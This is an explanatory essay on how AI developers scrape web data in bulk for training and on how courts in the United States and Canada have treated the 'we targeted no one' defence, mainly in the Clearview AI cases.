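# Bulk data collection and the "we targeted no one" defence in AI

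## How bulk collection works and what the defence claims

Bulk collection means gathering data on a very large scale without selecting the people it concerns. Companies that build AI systems collect data this way because language models learn by predicting text and need trillions of words for training. Most of those words come from the public web. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds, which is known as scraping. The copied pages include encyclopedia articles and software manuals, but also blogs, local news, CVs and forum posts about somebody's illness.

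When a person whose data was collected objects, or a regulator objects for them, the collector often answers that it was not looking for that person or for residents of their country, and that it collected their details along with everything else. The "we targeted no one" defence is the argument that the collector therefore owes less to the people in its data. "Untargeted" here means not aimed at particular people, groups or places, though a statute may define it more narrowly.

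The law that comes up most often is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal information in the European Union since 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a living person who can be identified, either directly or by combining it with other information. Names and photographs of faces count, and a CV is still personal data when it is on an open web page. The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it is responsible for that use.

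### From crawl to trained model

Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the web and gives the copies away. Its June 2026 archive alone contains 2.10 billion pages. No crawler can fetch everything, so it needs a rule for what to fetch next. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) explains that Common Crawl relies mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality. The score for each host (roughly, each website) is the sum of 1/d over every other host that can reach it, where d is the number of links on the shortest path. Well-connected sites score high and get more of the crawl. The calculation takes no account of people, which is about the best factual support the defence has. The crawl still collects plenty of personal writing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that blogspot.com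 is among its most frequent domains. Pages behind a login are not collected, which excludes much of social media.

The crawler picks up some information about location. By Common Crawl's count, domains that map to Europe, such as .de and .fr, supplied 29.7% of the pages in its 2026 crawls. About 45% of pages were under a domain that maps to some continent, and another 45% were under .com or .net, which map to none. *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* explains that a faulty exclusion list accidentally kept co.uk, com.au, com.br, co.jp and some twenty other domains out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. The .uk share of pages fell from 1.75% in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then recovered to 2.09% in 2024. A collector could evidently leave out British sites with a few lines of configuration, but leaving out British people would be much harder, since a photograph of someone in Leeds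 may well be on an American .com site.

A page's language can also indicate where its writer lives, though English indicates very little and Turkish more. According to Common Crawl's *Missing Language Classification*, every page in the archive since late 2018 has carried a label naming up to three languages. Developers routinely select pages by language. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, used each monthly index to find the Turkish records and fetched only those. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps only pages that a classifier confidently labels English or Chinese.

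Developers then filter the crawl and remove duplicates, which together discard most of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the research institute Ai2, describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. The developers blocked spam and adult sites, dropped pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and kept only English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced that to 9.7 billion. Software then sorted each remaining document into one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality tiers. Programs have therefore examined each of these documents several times before training starts, but they checked for quality and subject matter.

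A collector comes closest to knowing whose data it holds when it tries to remove personal details, because software must find a name before it can mask it. Collectors vary a lot in what they remove. The makers of FineWeb-2, a widely used multilingual dataset, mask email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). Names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers trained on part of the dataset. Anyone who finds their own details there can fill in an opt-out form.

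The Olmo 3 team filtered more carefully, at least for its academic PDFs. One model checked the first page of each file for government IDs, logins, or a link between a named person and their medical, employment or similar details. A smaller model classified the type of document. The team then considered whether that type of document was meant for the public, so a conference paper with a name and an employer would be kept, but a bank statement with the same two facts would be removed. This removed 4.9% of the files. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) point out in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* that the filter ran on subsets such as the PDFs, not on the whole corpus.

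Developers usually stop there because of cost. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, judge detectors built on language models too slow for datasets of this size and use pattern-matching rules instead. That judgement may not hold for the richest laboratories. OpenAI (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a tool built from its own language models that finds and masks names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data, and can tell an official business address from a private person's contact details.

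During training, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the tokens well. The developer doesn't need an index of people for this, and OpenAI says it doesn't make one. A collector can run every step up to this point without learning who anyone is. It could also learn a good deal along the way, with little effort for domain and language but considerable effort for names.

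### Personal data in the finished sets

The most thorough recent count covers DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers drew the images from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and released the set as a table of links, so anyone who wants the images has to scrape the web again. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) argue that an organisation that trains a model on the set either takes on a data controller's duties or processes the data on a controller's behalf.

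In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million samples, or 0.1% of the set. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. They extracted the text inside the remaining images, ran Presidio, a Microsoft detection tool, on that text and the captions, and searched for keywords. Because Presidio produced many false positives, they inspected the flagged samples by eye before counting them.

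The team counted CVs cautiously. Keyword searches turned up 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible CV or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The team then looked for a public profile or news item that matched each document on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year, and found one for 168. Scaling that up a thousandfold gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 CVs of traceable people in the full set. Some of the 168 listed disabilities, religion, criminal records or the birth dates of children. The sample also contained credit cards, passports, driving licences and a child's birth certificate.

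The face count is larger and harder to interpret. CommonPool's makers had run a face detector so that the download script would blur faces by default. Hong and colleagues took 100,000 samples and applied a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original tool had found none, and human checkers confirmed 854 of those as real people. That implies that the blurring misses faces in 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset. Most of these faces are tiny, under 400 square pixels, and many would not identify anyone without the caption. The CV figure seems to be stronger evidence, because the researchers found the person behind each CV.

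At the midpoint of the estimate, CVs make up about one sample in 76,000. A collector can fairly call that incidental, but it still amounts to roughly 168,000 people's employment histories, most with a phone number or email address attached. The data also often shows where people live. Of the 168 CVs, 112 gave a physical address, most commonly in India or the United States, with a substantial number in the EU. Of the rechecked images whose embedded camera data had a location field, 28.6% gave exact coordinates.

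The counts for text are cruder. Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile, an open text collection from 2020 that many researchers have used to train models, and hand-checked 1,750 detections to correct for errors. They estimate that it holds 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 278,000 North American phone numbers. Their rules had flagged 1.28 million phone numbers, but most were other strings of digits. The Pile is old and small by current standards, and newer collections may have been cleaned more thoroughly.

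Minamoto and colleagues searched 2.61 million Japanese web texts from Common Crawl for the categories of personal information that Japanese privacy law treats as sensitive. A name detector found names in 1.06 million of them, and two small language models narrowed these to 2,373 candidates. A larger model, with some manual correction, confirmed that 1,216 of the candidates tied an identifiable person to a sensitive fact, most often medical history (377) or disability (316). This is fewer than one in two thousand of the texts searched. At that rate, the full corpus of 184 million texts would contain roughly 86,000 such texts. The true figure is probably higher, because the method skipped any text in which the detector found no name and any candidate on which the two small models disagreed.

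### Clearview AI's search engine

Much of the case law on bulk collection concerns Clearview AI, a private American firm that sells facial recognition, mainly to police and other government agencies. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia describes how the system works in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). A crawler scans public websites, including Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, and copies every face it finds, along with the page title, link and description. Software measures each face and turns the measurements into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as a biometric identifier. Clearview stores all of this indefinitely. When a client uploads a photograph, the system searches for matching vectors and returns the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from.

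The court says the database held facial data for three billion people in 2017, and it cites an Australian tribunal's figure of 30 billion images in 2023. The 2017 figure is probably a count of images too, because Biometric Update quotes the lower court in the same case as writing of "more than three billion images".

The appeal judges describe the technology as "completely indifferent to location", which is the defence in its simplest form. Yet Clearview had agreed, in litigation in Illinois, to take steps to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block searches of those it already held. It told the British Columbia privacy commissioner, without explaining why, that it could not do the same there.

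Clearview and a language-model developer collect data in much the same way, so a ruling based on the act of scraping people's data without asking may also apply to general training. But Clearview builds an index of people and sells the ability to search it. A language-model developer has no use for such an index, so a ruling based on face vectors or on the power to search for someone applies less easily to general training. Image datasets fall somewhere between the two. CommonPool includes the coordinates of every face its detector found so that the faces can be blurred, and Hong and colleagues note that anyone could use the same coordinates to extract the faces.

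### The defence in developers' own words

OpenAI's public documents show how a leading developer words the argument. In the 2026 wording of its help article *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI writes that "our training data may incidentally include personal information" and that it does not use the data to build profiles of individuals or to contact them. Its privacy page, *Consumer Privacy*, says the models "learn about the world, not about private individuals". OpenAI does not say outright in either place that it does not seek out personal information. The closest it comes is saying that it does not intentionally gather data from behind paywalls or from the dark web, and that it filters out sites that aggregate personal information.

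The defence depends largely on the word "incidentally", which the same article partly undercuts. OpenAI accepts that its models may in some cases use personal information to learn how names and addresses work in language, or who public figures are, so some of this data is useful to it. OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests, a GDPR ground for using personal data without consent if the need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. A developer needs such a ground only if it accepts that it is using personal data. OpenAI therefore claims to use personal data lawfully and without targeting anyone, which is a weaker claim than saying it has none.

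Developers and their lawyers tend to run three separate arguments together under this heading.

When a foreign court or regulator claims jurisdiction over a collector, the collector argues that it aimed at no particular place. Ranking hosts by links supports this argument, as does Clearview's collection of data regardless of location. Choosing specific domains or languages weakens it. For example, a developer that fetches only Turkish pages would struggle to argue that it had no particular country in mind.

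The defence "we could not ask everyone" is a reply to laws that require consent or at least notice. A website's owner can turn crawlers away through robots.txt, a file that lists what they may fetch, but the owner is often not the data subject. Hong and colleagues describe a high-school student whose name and attendance at a queer event reached CommonPool through a news article, and a student has no say over a newspaper's robots.txt. The defence is most convincing for a name mentioned in passing, and less so for a CV with an email address at the top.

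When collectors face a claim for compensation, or a court that requires proof of harm before it will hear a case, they argue that no one can show injury from their own data. This argument depends partly on scale, since one person's page is a tiny part of a dataset with trillions of tokens. It also depends on what training does. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases" and maintains that they keep no copies of what they learned from. Researchers test this claim by trying to recover training text from finished models. Even if a collector is right about injury, it may still lose on consent, because a data protection regulator can usually act without finding anyone who has suffered a loss.

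## United States courts and collectors that aimed at no state

A collector sued outside its home state can try to end the case before the privacy claims are argued by denying that the court has personal jurisdiction, or power over the defendant. Personal jurisdiction depends on the defendant's own links with the state. It is separate from regulatory reach, which is the range of people and conduct that a statute covers. The fact that a crawler collects data regardless of location can help a collector on both points, but it has helped most on jurisdiction.

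A claimant can bring any claim against a company in a state where it is "at home", usually the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Courts call this general jurisdiction. Clearview's home is New York. In other states the claimant needs specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with the company's dealings with that state.

### How the test works

In *State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the Vermont Supreme Court set out the test for specific jurisdiction, drawn from US Supreme Court decisions. The claimant must first show purposeful availment, meaning that the defendant deliberately took up the privilege of doing business in the state. Accidental contacts don't count, and neither do contacts that only the claimant or a third party created. But the defendant need not have singled the state out. In *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984), the publisher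 sold its magazine to a national audience, including 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month in New Hampshire. It could be sued for libel there because it was continuously and deliberately exploiting the New Hampshire market.

The claim must also arise out of those contacts or relate to them. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned crashes in Montana and Minnesota involving cars that Ford had made and first sold elsewhere. The Supreme Court let both suits proceed because Ford marketed the same models in those states. It held that the contacts need not have caused the injury, though there are "real limits" to what counts as related.

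Finally, the court considers fairness, weighing the burden on the defendant, the state's interest in the dispute, the claimant's interest in a convenient remedy, and the states' shared interest in resolving disputes efficiently and advancing common policies. A defendant that deliberately directed its activities at residents needs a "compelling case" to win on fairness, so the parties mostly argue about the earlier steps.

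Claimants who can't show that the defendant did business in the state sometimes rely on the "effects test" from *Calder v. Jones* (1984). A reporter and an editor in Florida had produced a National Enquirer article about Shirley Jones, an entertainer who lived and worked in California. California courts could hear her libel claim because California was the focus of both the story and the harm. Courts that apply this test look for an intentional wrong that was expressly aimed at the state and did its main harm there, and a collector that says it targeted no one is denying that it aimed at the state.

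*Walden v. Fiore* (2014) is the collectors' best precedent. A police officer at Atlanta airport had seized cash from two gamblers on their way to Nevada, and they sued him there. The Supreme Court held that they could not, because the officer had done nothing in Nevada and had sent nothing there. It reasoned that limits on jurisdiction exist mainly to protect the defendant's liberty, not the claimant's convenience. If a claimant's home were enough, other people's choices about where to live would decide where the defendant had to appear. The Court therefore looks for links between the defendant and the state itself, not merely with people who live in it. This makes it harder for a data subject to sue in her home state, since her residence is often the only link she can offer. The Court did leave room for argument about the internet. Meta (2026) later reminded it of a footnote in *Walden*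 saying that virtual contacts may raise "very different questions".

### Vermont's case against Clearview

Vermont first sued Clearview in 2020. Clearview asked the Vermont Superior Court to dismiss the case on half a dozen grounds, which did not include lack of personal jurisdiction. The case ended when a judge ruled that the state had filed it in the wrong county.

Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, sued Clearview AI again in April 2025. According to her office's *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025), the company maps the faces of Vermonters, including children, without their knowledge and sells access to the results. The state argued that this broke its Consumer Protection Act and sought civil penalties, an end to most of Clearview's practices relating to Vermont, and the deletion of Vermonters' photographs.

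This time Clearview contested jurisdiction. At a hearing in November, Judge Daniel Richardson wondered whether 19th-century rules could keep pace with borderless scraping (Dinzeo, 2025, *Vermont judge skeptical AG has jurisdiction to sue Clearview AI over scraping*). He applied those rules anyway and dismissed the case in December (*State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc*, Vermont Superior Court, 2025).

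Richardson accepted that Clearview had probably scraped data about current residents of Vermont and that some of it was in the database. But he wrote that "one has to squint" to see how Clearview might have entered the state on purpose. The company had no customers there and no dealings with the people in its data. He found no credible allegation that the scraping took place in Vermont, and nothing in the record to suggest that Clearview had aimed at Vermonters or a Vermont market.

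At this stage, the state only had to point to specific facts that would support jurisdiction if true, and it offered four.

The state's main point was that the database held information about Vermonters. Richardson quoted *Walden* at length and replied that this might link Clearview to those people, but not to Vermont. The state also noted that the federal Department of Homeland Security, a Clearview customer, has an office in Vermont. Richardson called this "virtually irrelevant", since the department's links to Vermont are not Clearview's and nobody had shown that the Vermont office used the service. Clearview had also once offered a free trial to Northfield Savings Bank, a Vermont business that apparently never became a customer. Richardson thought this mostly showed that any plans for Vermont had failed.

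The state's remaining fact was that in 2020 Clearview joined Vermont's register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. The state presented this as an admission that Clearview deliberately targets Vermonters' information. But testimony from a Clearview representative, which the state had filed, indicated that the company registered because it thought the statute required it to. Richardson held that registering was not an activity in Vermont, and that the four facts were no stronger together than separately. Registration does suggest that Clearview knew it might hold Vermonters' data, but under *Walden*, knowing that someone has ties to a state is not the same as acting there.

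Richardson added that any link between Clearview and Vermont through a resident's data would break as soon as that resident left. In a footnote, he wrote that it was also unclear what interest Vermont would have in someone who moved there after Clearview had taken their data elsewhere. This shows how little control a collector has over such links. It is a less convincing reason to ignore them, because a court can ask where people lived when the alleged wrong took place, as it could have done if Shirley Jones had left California.

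In another footnote, Richardson wrote that the information in public images "does not strictly 'belong' to the individuals", because people have collectively made it widely and freely available through social media, news articles, staff pages and blogs. That seems to be an argument about whether Clearview did anything wrong, more than about where it can be sued. It also does not account for people whose photographs somebody else posted. Richardson said he did not mean to minimize the dangers the state described, but thought they called for a legislative or administrative response.

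In response, Clark told VTDigger that the ruling dealt with Clearview's contacts with buyers and left out the residents in the database, who she thought probably number in the hundreds of thousands. "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased," she said. Richardson had in fact considered the residents first and decided that their presence in the database carried no weight. But Clark had found the gap in the doctrine, because a company that sells residents' data to somebody else may create no link with their state, although selling to the residents themselves would create one.

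Clark called on Vermont's legislature to act, but new duties for face-scraping companies would not be enough to bring Clearview into a Vermont court, because the state's jurisdiction statute already gives its courts all the power the US Constitution allows. Clark said her office was considering its options for an appeal. No appeal has been reported, and Richardson noted none when he cited his own ruling in May 2026.

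He had drawn support from *Dalal v. Clearview AI*, a federal case in New Jersey with the same result. In May 2025 a magistrate judge there recommended dismissing the case for lack of personal jurisdiction, and the district court adopted the recommendation in June. *Clearview AI seeks to dismiss Vermont AG's scraping suit* (MLex, 2025) quotes Clearview's motion in Vermont, which apparently refers to the same decision. Clearview argues that scraping done elsewhere does not expose it to suit in a place "where it has no contacts and which it does not target".

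Clearview had lost this argument in Illinois five years earlier because it had customers there. *Mutnick v. Clearview AI, Inc.* (2020) was a class action in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's face geometry. Clearview's founders swore that they had never targeted businesses in Illinois, and the company pointed out that it had also taken the data of millions of other Americans and sold its database in other states. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman held that Clearview need not have targeted Illinois exclusively. She noted that its founders had signed hundreds of agreements with Illinois agencies and private bodies, including the Chicago, Rockford and Naperville police. She also mentioned that some of the images came from companies that were based or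 had servers in Illinois, but because of the sales she did not need to decide whether scraping from those servers would have been enough.

### Companies with users in the state

Vermont's highest court had rejected Meta's "no targeting" argument less than four months before the Clearview ruling. The state accused Meta of designing Instagram to be addictive to teenagers and of misleading the public about the app's safety. Meta replied that it had not directed its activities at Vermont in particular and that users had chosen to sign up.

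At least 29,000 Vermont teenagers used Instagram every day between July 2020 and June 2021. Meta required users to let it collect personal information, and it sold advertising space to Vermont businesses that wanted to reach them. It also studied how Vermont teenagers used the app so that it could make them use it more. The Vermont Supreme Court compared Instagram to *Hustler* magazine and held that it made no difference if Meta did the same in every other state. The court found the claims sufficiently related to these contacts because the state was challenging the business model itself. It accepted that "mere accessibility" in a state may not be enough for jurisdiction, which leaves an opening for website owners.

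Meta took the case to the US Supreme Court, which declined in May 2026 to hear it. Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed* that the order gave no reasons, so the Vermont decision stands without the Court's endorsement. Meta settled with the state that August for $92.7 million, according to Novak (2026) in *Vermont to Receive $92.7 Million in Settlement With Meta*.

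Richardson had to apply the *Meta* decision in the Vermont Superior Court's *State of Vermont v. TikTok Inc* (2026). TikTok described its contacts with the state as "merely incidental to providing a globally accessible platform" and stressed that, unlike Meta, it had not studied Vermonters. Richardson was not persuaded, because TikTok had thousands of users in Vermont, contracted with each of them and sold their data to marketers, and a company can direct substantial business into a state without researching it. He also quoted the saying that if you are not paying for the product, you are the product. That is close to Clark's complaint about Clearview, except that the people in this case had signed up as users.

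In April 2025, an enlarged panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled by ten votes to one in *Briskin v. Shopify* that Brandon Briskin, a Californian, could sue the Canadian company Shopify in California, according to Reuters' *Shopify must face data privacy lawsuit in US* (2025). Briskin had bought athletic wear from an online shop that used Shopify's software. He alleged that Shopify put tracking cookies on his iPhone without his consent.

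Shopify argued, much as a scraper might, that it operated nationwide. Duane Morris' *En Banc Ninth Circuit Decision Could Significantly Increase Possible Forums* quotes the company's claim to be "agnostic as to the location" of the people whose data it took. The judges overruled earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that had required claimants to show "differential targeting", meaning that the company treated their state differently from others. Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit Overrules Differential Targeting Personal Jurisdiction Standard* reproduces the passage in which the judges wrote that such a rule would have the "perverse effect" of letting a company direct its activities at all fifty states and yet escape jurisdiction.

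Briskin won on jurisdiction, but Goldman points out in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* that when the case returned to the trial court, the judge found no violation of California law.

### Scrapers with no users there

The *Meta* decision does not help Vermont against Clearview. It rests on the principle that a company that makes money from a state's market should answer to that state's courts, and Clearview had no market in Vermont.

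*Briskin* is harder to limit to its facts. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* quotes language saying that Shopify aimed at California through its "extraction, maintenance, and commercial distribution" of Californians' personal data. Public Citizen represented Briskin. Read alone, those words describe Clearview fairly well, but the facts were different. Shopify allegedly put software on a phone in California, and it knew from its geolocation technology where the phone was. A crawler requests a page from a server, which may be in another state or country, and need not access the data subject's device. The collector might later learn, if it checks, that the page contains a Californian's address.

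So *Briskin* rejects the argument that a company that treats all states alike has aimed at none of them, but some act directed into the state is probably still needed. If storing a resident's data were enough, jurisdiction would again be decided by where the resident lives, which *Walden* rules out. Richardson made a similar distinction at the Vermont hearing. According to Biometric Update's *Vermont judge weighs jurisdiction claims in lawsuit against Clearview AI*, he observed that both Meta and Shopify had consumers in the state who dealt with them directly.

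A group of New Jersey cases from March 2026 comes closer to Clark's position. Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families demand that a company stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers. The state passed it after a gunman found a federal judge's address online and killed her son. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corporation v. Quantarium Alliance, LLC* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, Judge Harvey Bartle considered whether the court had jurisdiction over eight data businesses sued under the law. The claimants lost on the effects test, which requires an intentional wrong, because a company can break Daniel's Law through negligence. Bartle found jurisdiction over seven of the eight under the ordinary test.

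These companies got their data from other suppliers and public records, so like Clearview they could hold details of people they had never dealt with. Quantarium, which sells property reports, did not track whether a report it sold included New Jersey residents. Another company, Spy Dialer, charged its users nothing and had no contracts with New Jersey companies or government bodies. Bartle gave most weight to the facts that personal information about residents was the product itself and that the companies offered it to people in New Jersey. One people-search site had only 499 active users with New Jersey zip codes, who brought in about $35,000 in 2024.

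The eighth business was True Software Scandinavia, the Swedish developer of a caller-identification app. It served only users in Europe, while a separate company served the United States. Bartle dismissed the claims against it, also noting that it held New Jersey data only in very rare cases, if at all. These rulings suggest that holding data on a state's residents, "the purchased", can count heavily against a scraper that also has buyers or users in the state. No court discussed here has treated holding such data as sufficient alone.

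### Companies that build AI systems

Several suits over face data and AI ended at this stage. In *Stein v. Clarifai* (2021), described in Privacy World's *Seven Cents in Website Revenue Just Doesn't Cut It* (2021), the claimant alleged that Clarifai, an AI company, had harvested OkCupid profile photographs to build a database for training its software. Clarifai said it did not know where OkCupid's users were. It had sold 58 demographic models to two customers in Illinois for about seven cents in total. The federal court in Illinois held that these sales were too little to establish jurisdiction without evidence that Clarifai had targeted the state's residents. Otherwise, it reasoned, a claimant could sue "in literally any state" to which a company had shipped one item.

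Tyrone Brantley's case against Prisma Labs is closer to general training. Prisma makes Lensa, an app that turns selfies into drawings, and Brantley alleged that the company had trained its system on his face without consent. He said his photographs were almost certainly in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images from across the web. Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024) reports that the Illinois judge found Prisma's activities insufficiently targeted at the state. Brantley also could not plausibly show that Prisma had used his data, and failure to show injury can defeat a case even in a court with jurisdiction.

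Having some local users did not always change the result. The Canadian company Wemagine makes an app that turns faces into cartoons, and Illinois users saw third-party advertising in it. An Illinois judge still would not hear a biometric privacy class action against the company, according to Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time*. That is not easy to reconcile with the later *Meta* and *TikTok* rulings, although the Vermont courts had much more evidence of local business.

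The developer of a widely used chatbot is in a weaker position than Clarifai was. It has users in every state, many of whom pay, so it can hardly deny purposeful contact. It would do better to argue that the claim is unrelated to those users. Papa Johns won on that ground in the Third Circuit in *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), which Bartle discusses. The company had about 85 restaurants in Pennsylvania, but the claim concerned code on its website that recorded visitors' behaviour. The court called the question close but found the restaurants and local advertising too loosely related to that recording.

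A chatbot developer could likewise say that its subscriptions in Vermont are unconnected to crawling a server in Virginia. The claimant would answer that the product is made from the data. Bartle accepted a similar argument about data brokers, but those companies pass on the address that someone wants to hide, whereas a language model normally produces new text. A claimant would therefore have a considerably better case if a chatbot had repeated her details to people in her state than if she objected only to the copying.

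### Why a targeting rule might be fair

The collectors' best argument is predictability. The requirement of purposeful contact lets a company arrange its affairs so that it knows roughly where it may have to defend itself. A crawl of billions of pages will collect data about residents of all fifty states. If that were enough for jurisdiction, a university laboratory or a small non-profit could face suits in every state, even if it had no users outside its own city.

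Critics of the recent decisions think courts have already gone too far. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for online businesses, told the US Supreme Court that the *Meta* ruling left companies uncertain where claimants could sue them. Farrugia's *Beyond Borders* (2025), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, makes a similar complaint about *Briskin*. Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks how Shopify could avoid jurisdiction in California, and whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere.

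A company that sells everywhere can reasonably expect to be sued wherever it has a substantial business. Iowa and 46 other states and commonwealths supported Vermont against Meta. That expectation is less reasonable for a scraper, which takes data from a state's residents but earns no money there. Much of the disagreement is about whether taking from a state's residents should count in the same way as selling to them. *Walden* favours the collectors on this, but it concerned a man who seized cash in an airport, and the Supreme Court has not said how it applies to a company that copies data about millions of people.

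The predictability argument is also weaker because scrapers can partly avoid a state. Clearview AI described its filtering of Illinois faces to the court there as "comprehensive steps". The filtering is bound to miss people, but it shows that a collector can make some choices about geography once it has a reason to.

### When a state's statute stops at its border

A claimant can avoid the dispute over jurisdiction by suing the collector where it is based, but her own state's law may not apply to the claim. Illinois courts presume that a state statute does not cover events outside Illinois unless the legislature said so. A claimant under the state's biometric privacy act must therefore show that the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, even if the court has jurisdiction over the defendant.

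In *Vance v. Microsoft* and *Vance v. Amazon*, Illinois residents sued the two companies in Washington State, where both have their headquarters. The companies had obtained copies of Diversity in Faces, an IBM dataset of face photographs with measurements and other annotations, which included pictures of the residents. The claims failed at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge rules on the evidence without a trial. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that evidence from the companies showed no connection between their conduct and Illinois. The evidence also showed that they had not used the dataset to improve their own products, which defeated a separate claim of unjust enrichment.

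Clearview made the same argument in the Illinois litigation, saying it had scraped the images and built the database in New York. Inside Class Actions' *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview* (2022) reports that the judge rejected it at the pleading stage, before either side had tested the evidence. The decisions do not necessarily conflict, because the *Vance* claims failed at a later stage and Clearview had customers in Illinois.

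General training looks more like *Vance*. A developer may crawl from one state, filter in another and train in a third, and the data subject may live in none of them. If a court asks where the company did its work, a state privacy statute will often not apply. The result could differ if the court asked where the person was when she lost control of her data, which was the question raised in the British Columbia dispute over Clearview.

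## Privacy laws that follow the person

A privacy statute can apply based on where a company operates, where it copies data, or where the people in the data are. The last kind gives bulk collectors the most trouble, because their crawlers collect residents' data whether or not anyone was looking for those residents. Clearview challenged the reach of such laws in Canada and the United Kingdom. It lost in Canada. In the UK it won at first, lost on appeal and is waiting for a further ruling.

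### Clearview's appeal in British Columbia

In early 2020 the privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta, Québec and Canada began a joint investigation, after press reports that Clearview was marketing its service to Canadian clients. Clearview left the Canadian market during the investigation. The commissioners concluded in February 2021 that it had broken the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. That December, the British Columbia commissioner ordered it not to offer the service in the province, and to make "best efforts" both to stop collecting the faces of people there without consent and to delete the faces it already had. Clearview asked the courts to set the order aside. It lost in 2024, and again in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in February 2026.

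Clearview first argued that the province could not constitutionally apply its Personal Information Protection Act to an American company. A Canadian province can regulate an outsider only if the two have a "real and substantial connection". Under the Supreme Court of Canada's decisions in *Unifund* (2003) and *Sharp* (2023), a court looks at how the province, the subject of the law and the company relate to one another. It then considers whether applying the law would respect other jurisdictions and be fair to the company. The province's connection need not be the strongest, so several jurisdictions can regulate the same conduct.

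Clearview accepted that the regulator had power over it before July 2020, because it was then marketing its service in the province. But it argued that a regulator loses that power when a company leaves. Justice Iyer, writing for a unanimous panel of three, disagreed. In *Sharp*, a Québec regulator had pursued people over a share-price fraud years after they had stopped doing business there.

The later period matters more for other scrapers, because by then Clearview had no clients in British Columbia and only its crawler linked it to the province. Clearview relied on *SOCAN* (2004), a Supreme Court decision about music downloads in which the judges considered the locations of the content provider, host server, intermediaries and end user. Clearview pointed out that nobody had shown where its servers or Facebook's were, and that its end users were outside the province. Iyer thought these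 factors had lost much of their relevance in twenty years, since people now upload and download from anywhere and companies need not keep their servers nearby.

Clearview also argued that it was indifferent to location, so any faces it took from British Columbia were "incidental" to its business. Iyer concluded from the same indifference that access to the province, like access to everywhere else, was essential. Clearview's success depends on collecting faces worldwide, and the company said it could not exclude British Columbia from its crawl.

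This answers the claim that the collection was "incidental", but it relies heavily on Clearview's claim that it could not leave the province out. Worldwide collection can be essential to a business even if no single province is, and Clearview could presumably sell much the same product without British Columbians in it. It had already taken steps to exclude Illinois, which are described in the British case *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (Upper Tribunal, 2025). Clearview blocked searches of photographs whose embedded data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped creating face vectors from images on servers with Illinois IP addresses, or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in the address. But by its own estimate only 2% of the images in its database carried location data, so similar steps in British Columbia would have missed most of the faces.

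A collector gains little from the "we targeted no one" defence, whether or not it can exclude a place. If it can't, then on Iyer's reasoning it depends on that place, and if it can, it has chosen not to exclude it.

### The single photograph

Clearview objected that, on this reasoning, the Act would apply as soon as its crawlers collected "a single photograph of a single person in British Columbia" from a server anywhere in the world. Iyer replied that the case before the court was different. Clearview had collected billions of images, said it could not restrict its crawler geographically, and had identified no criteria that limited what it took.

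That reply decides the case but does not answer the objection, because Iyer did not say how many photographs would be enough. She did contrast the "incidental touching" of someone's public data with a systematic collection, regardless of jurisdiction, that a company exploits by disclosing it to clients interested in an individual. By that distinction, a university crawl that picked up a few hundred residents would probably fall outside the Act, though more because of its purpose than the number.

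Clearview warned that the Act would also cover any foreign website that logged the location of a visitor from British Columbia, and that companies would face competing regulators. Iyer did not think her ruling settled cases like the website. The overlap between regulators did not trouble her. In *Sharp*, the Supreme Court had approved a description of overlapping securities regulation as "a feature, not a flaw".

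She was more concerned about what would happen if the Act did not apply. Clearview and any other company that collected personal information with a global search engine would then, she wrote, be immune from domestic privacy laws. "Immune" is a little strong, since Clearview's home state of New York could still regulate it, but people in British Columbia cannot vote for New York's lawmakers.

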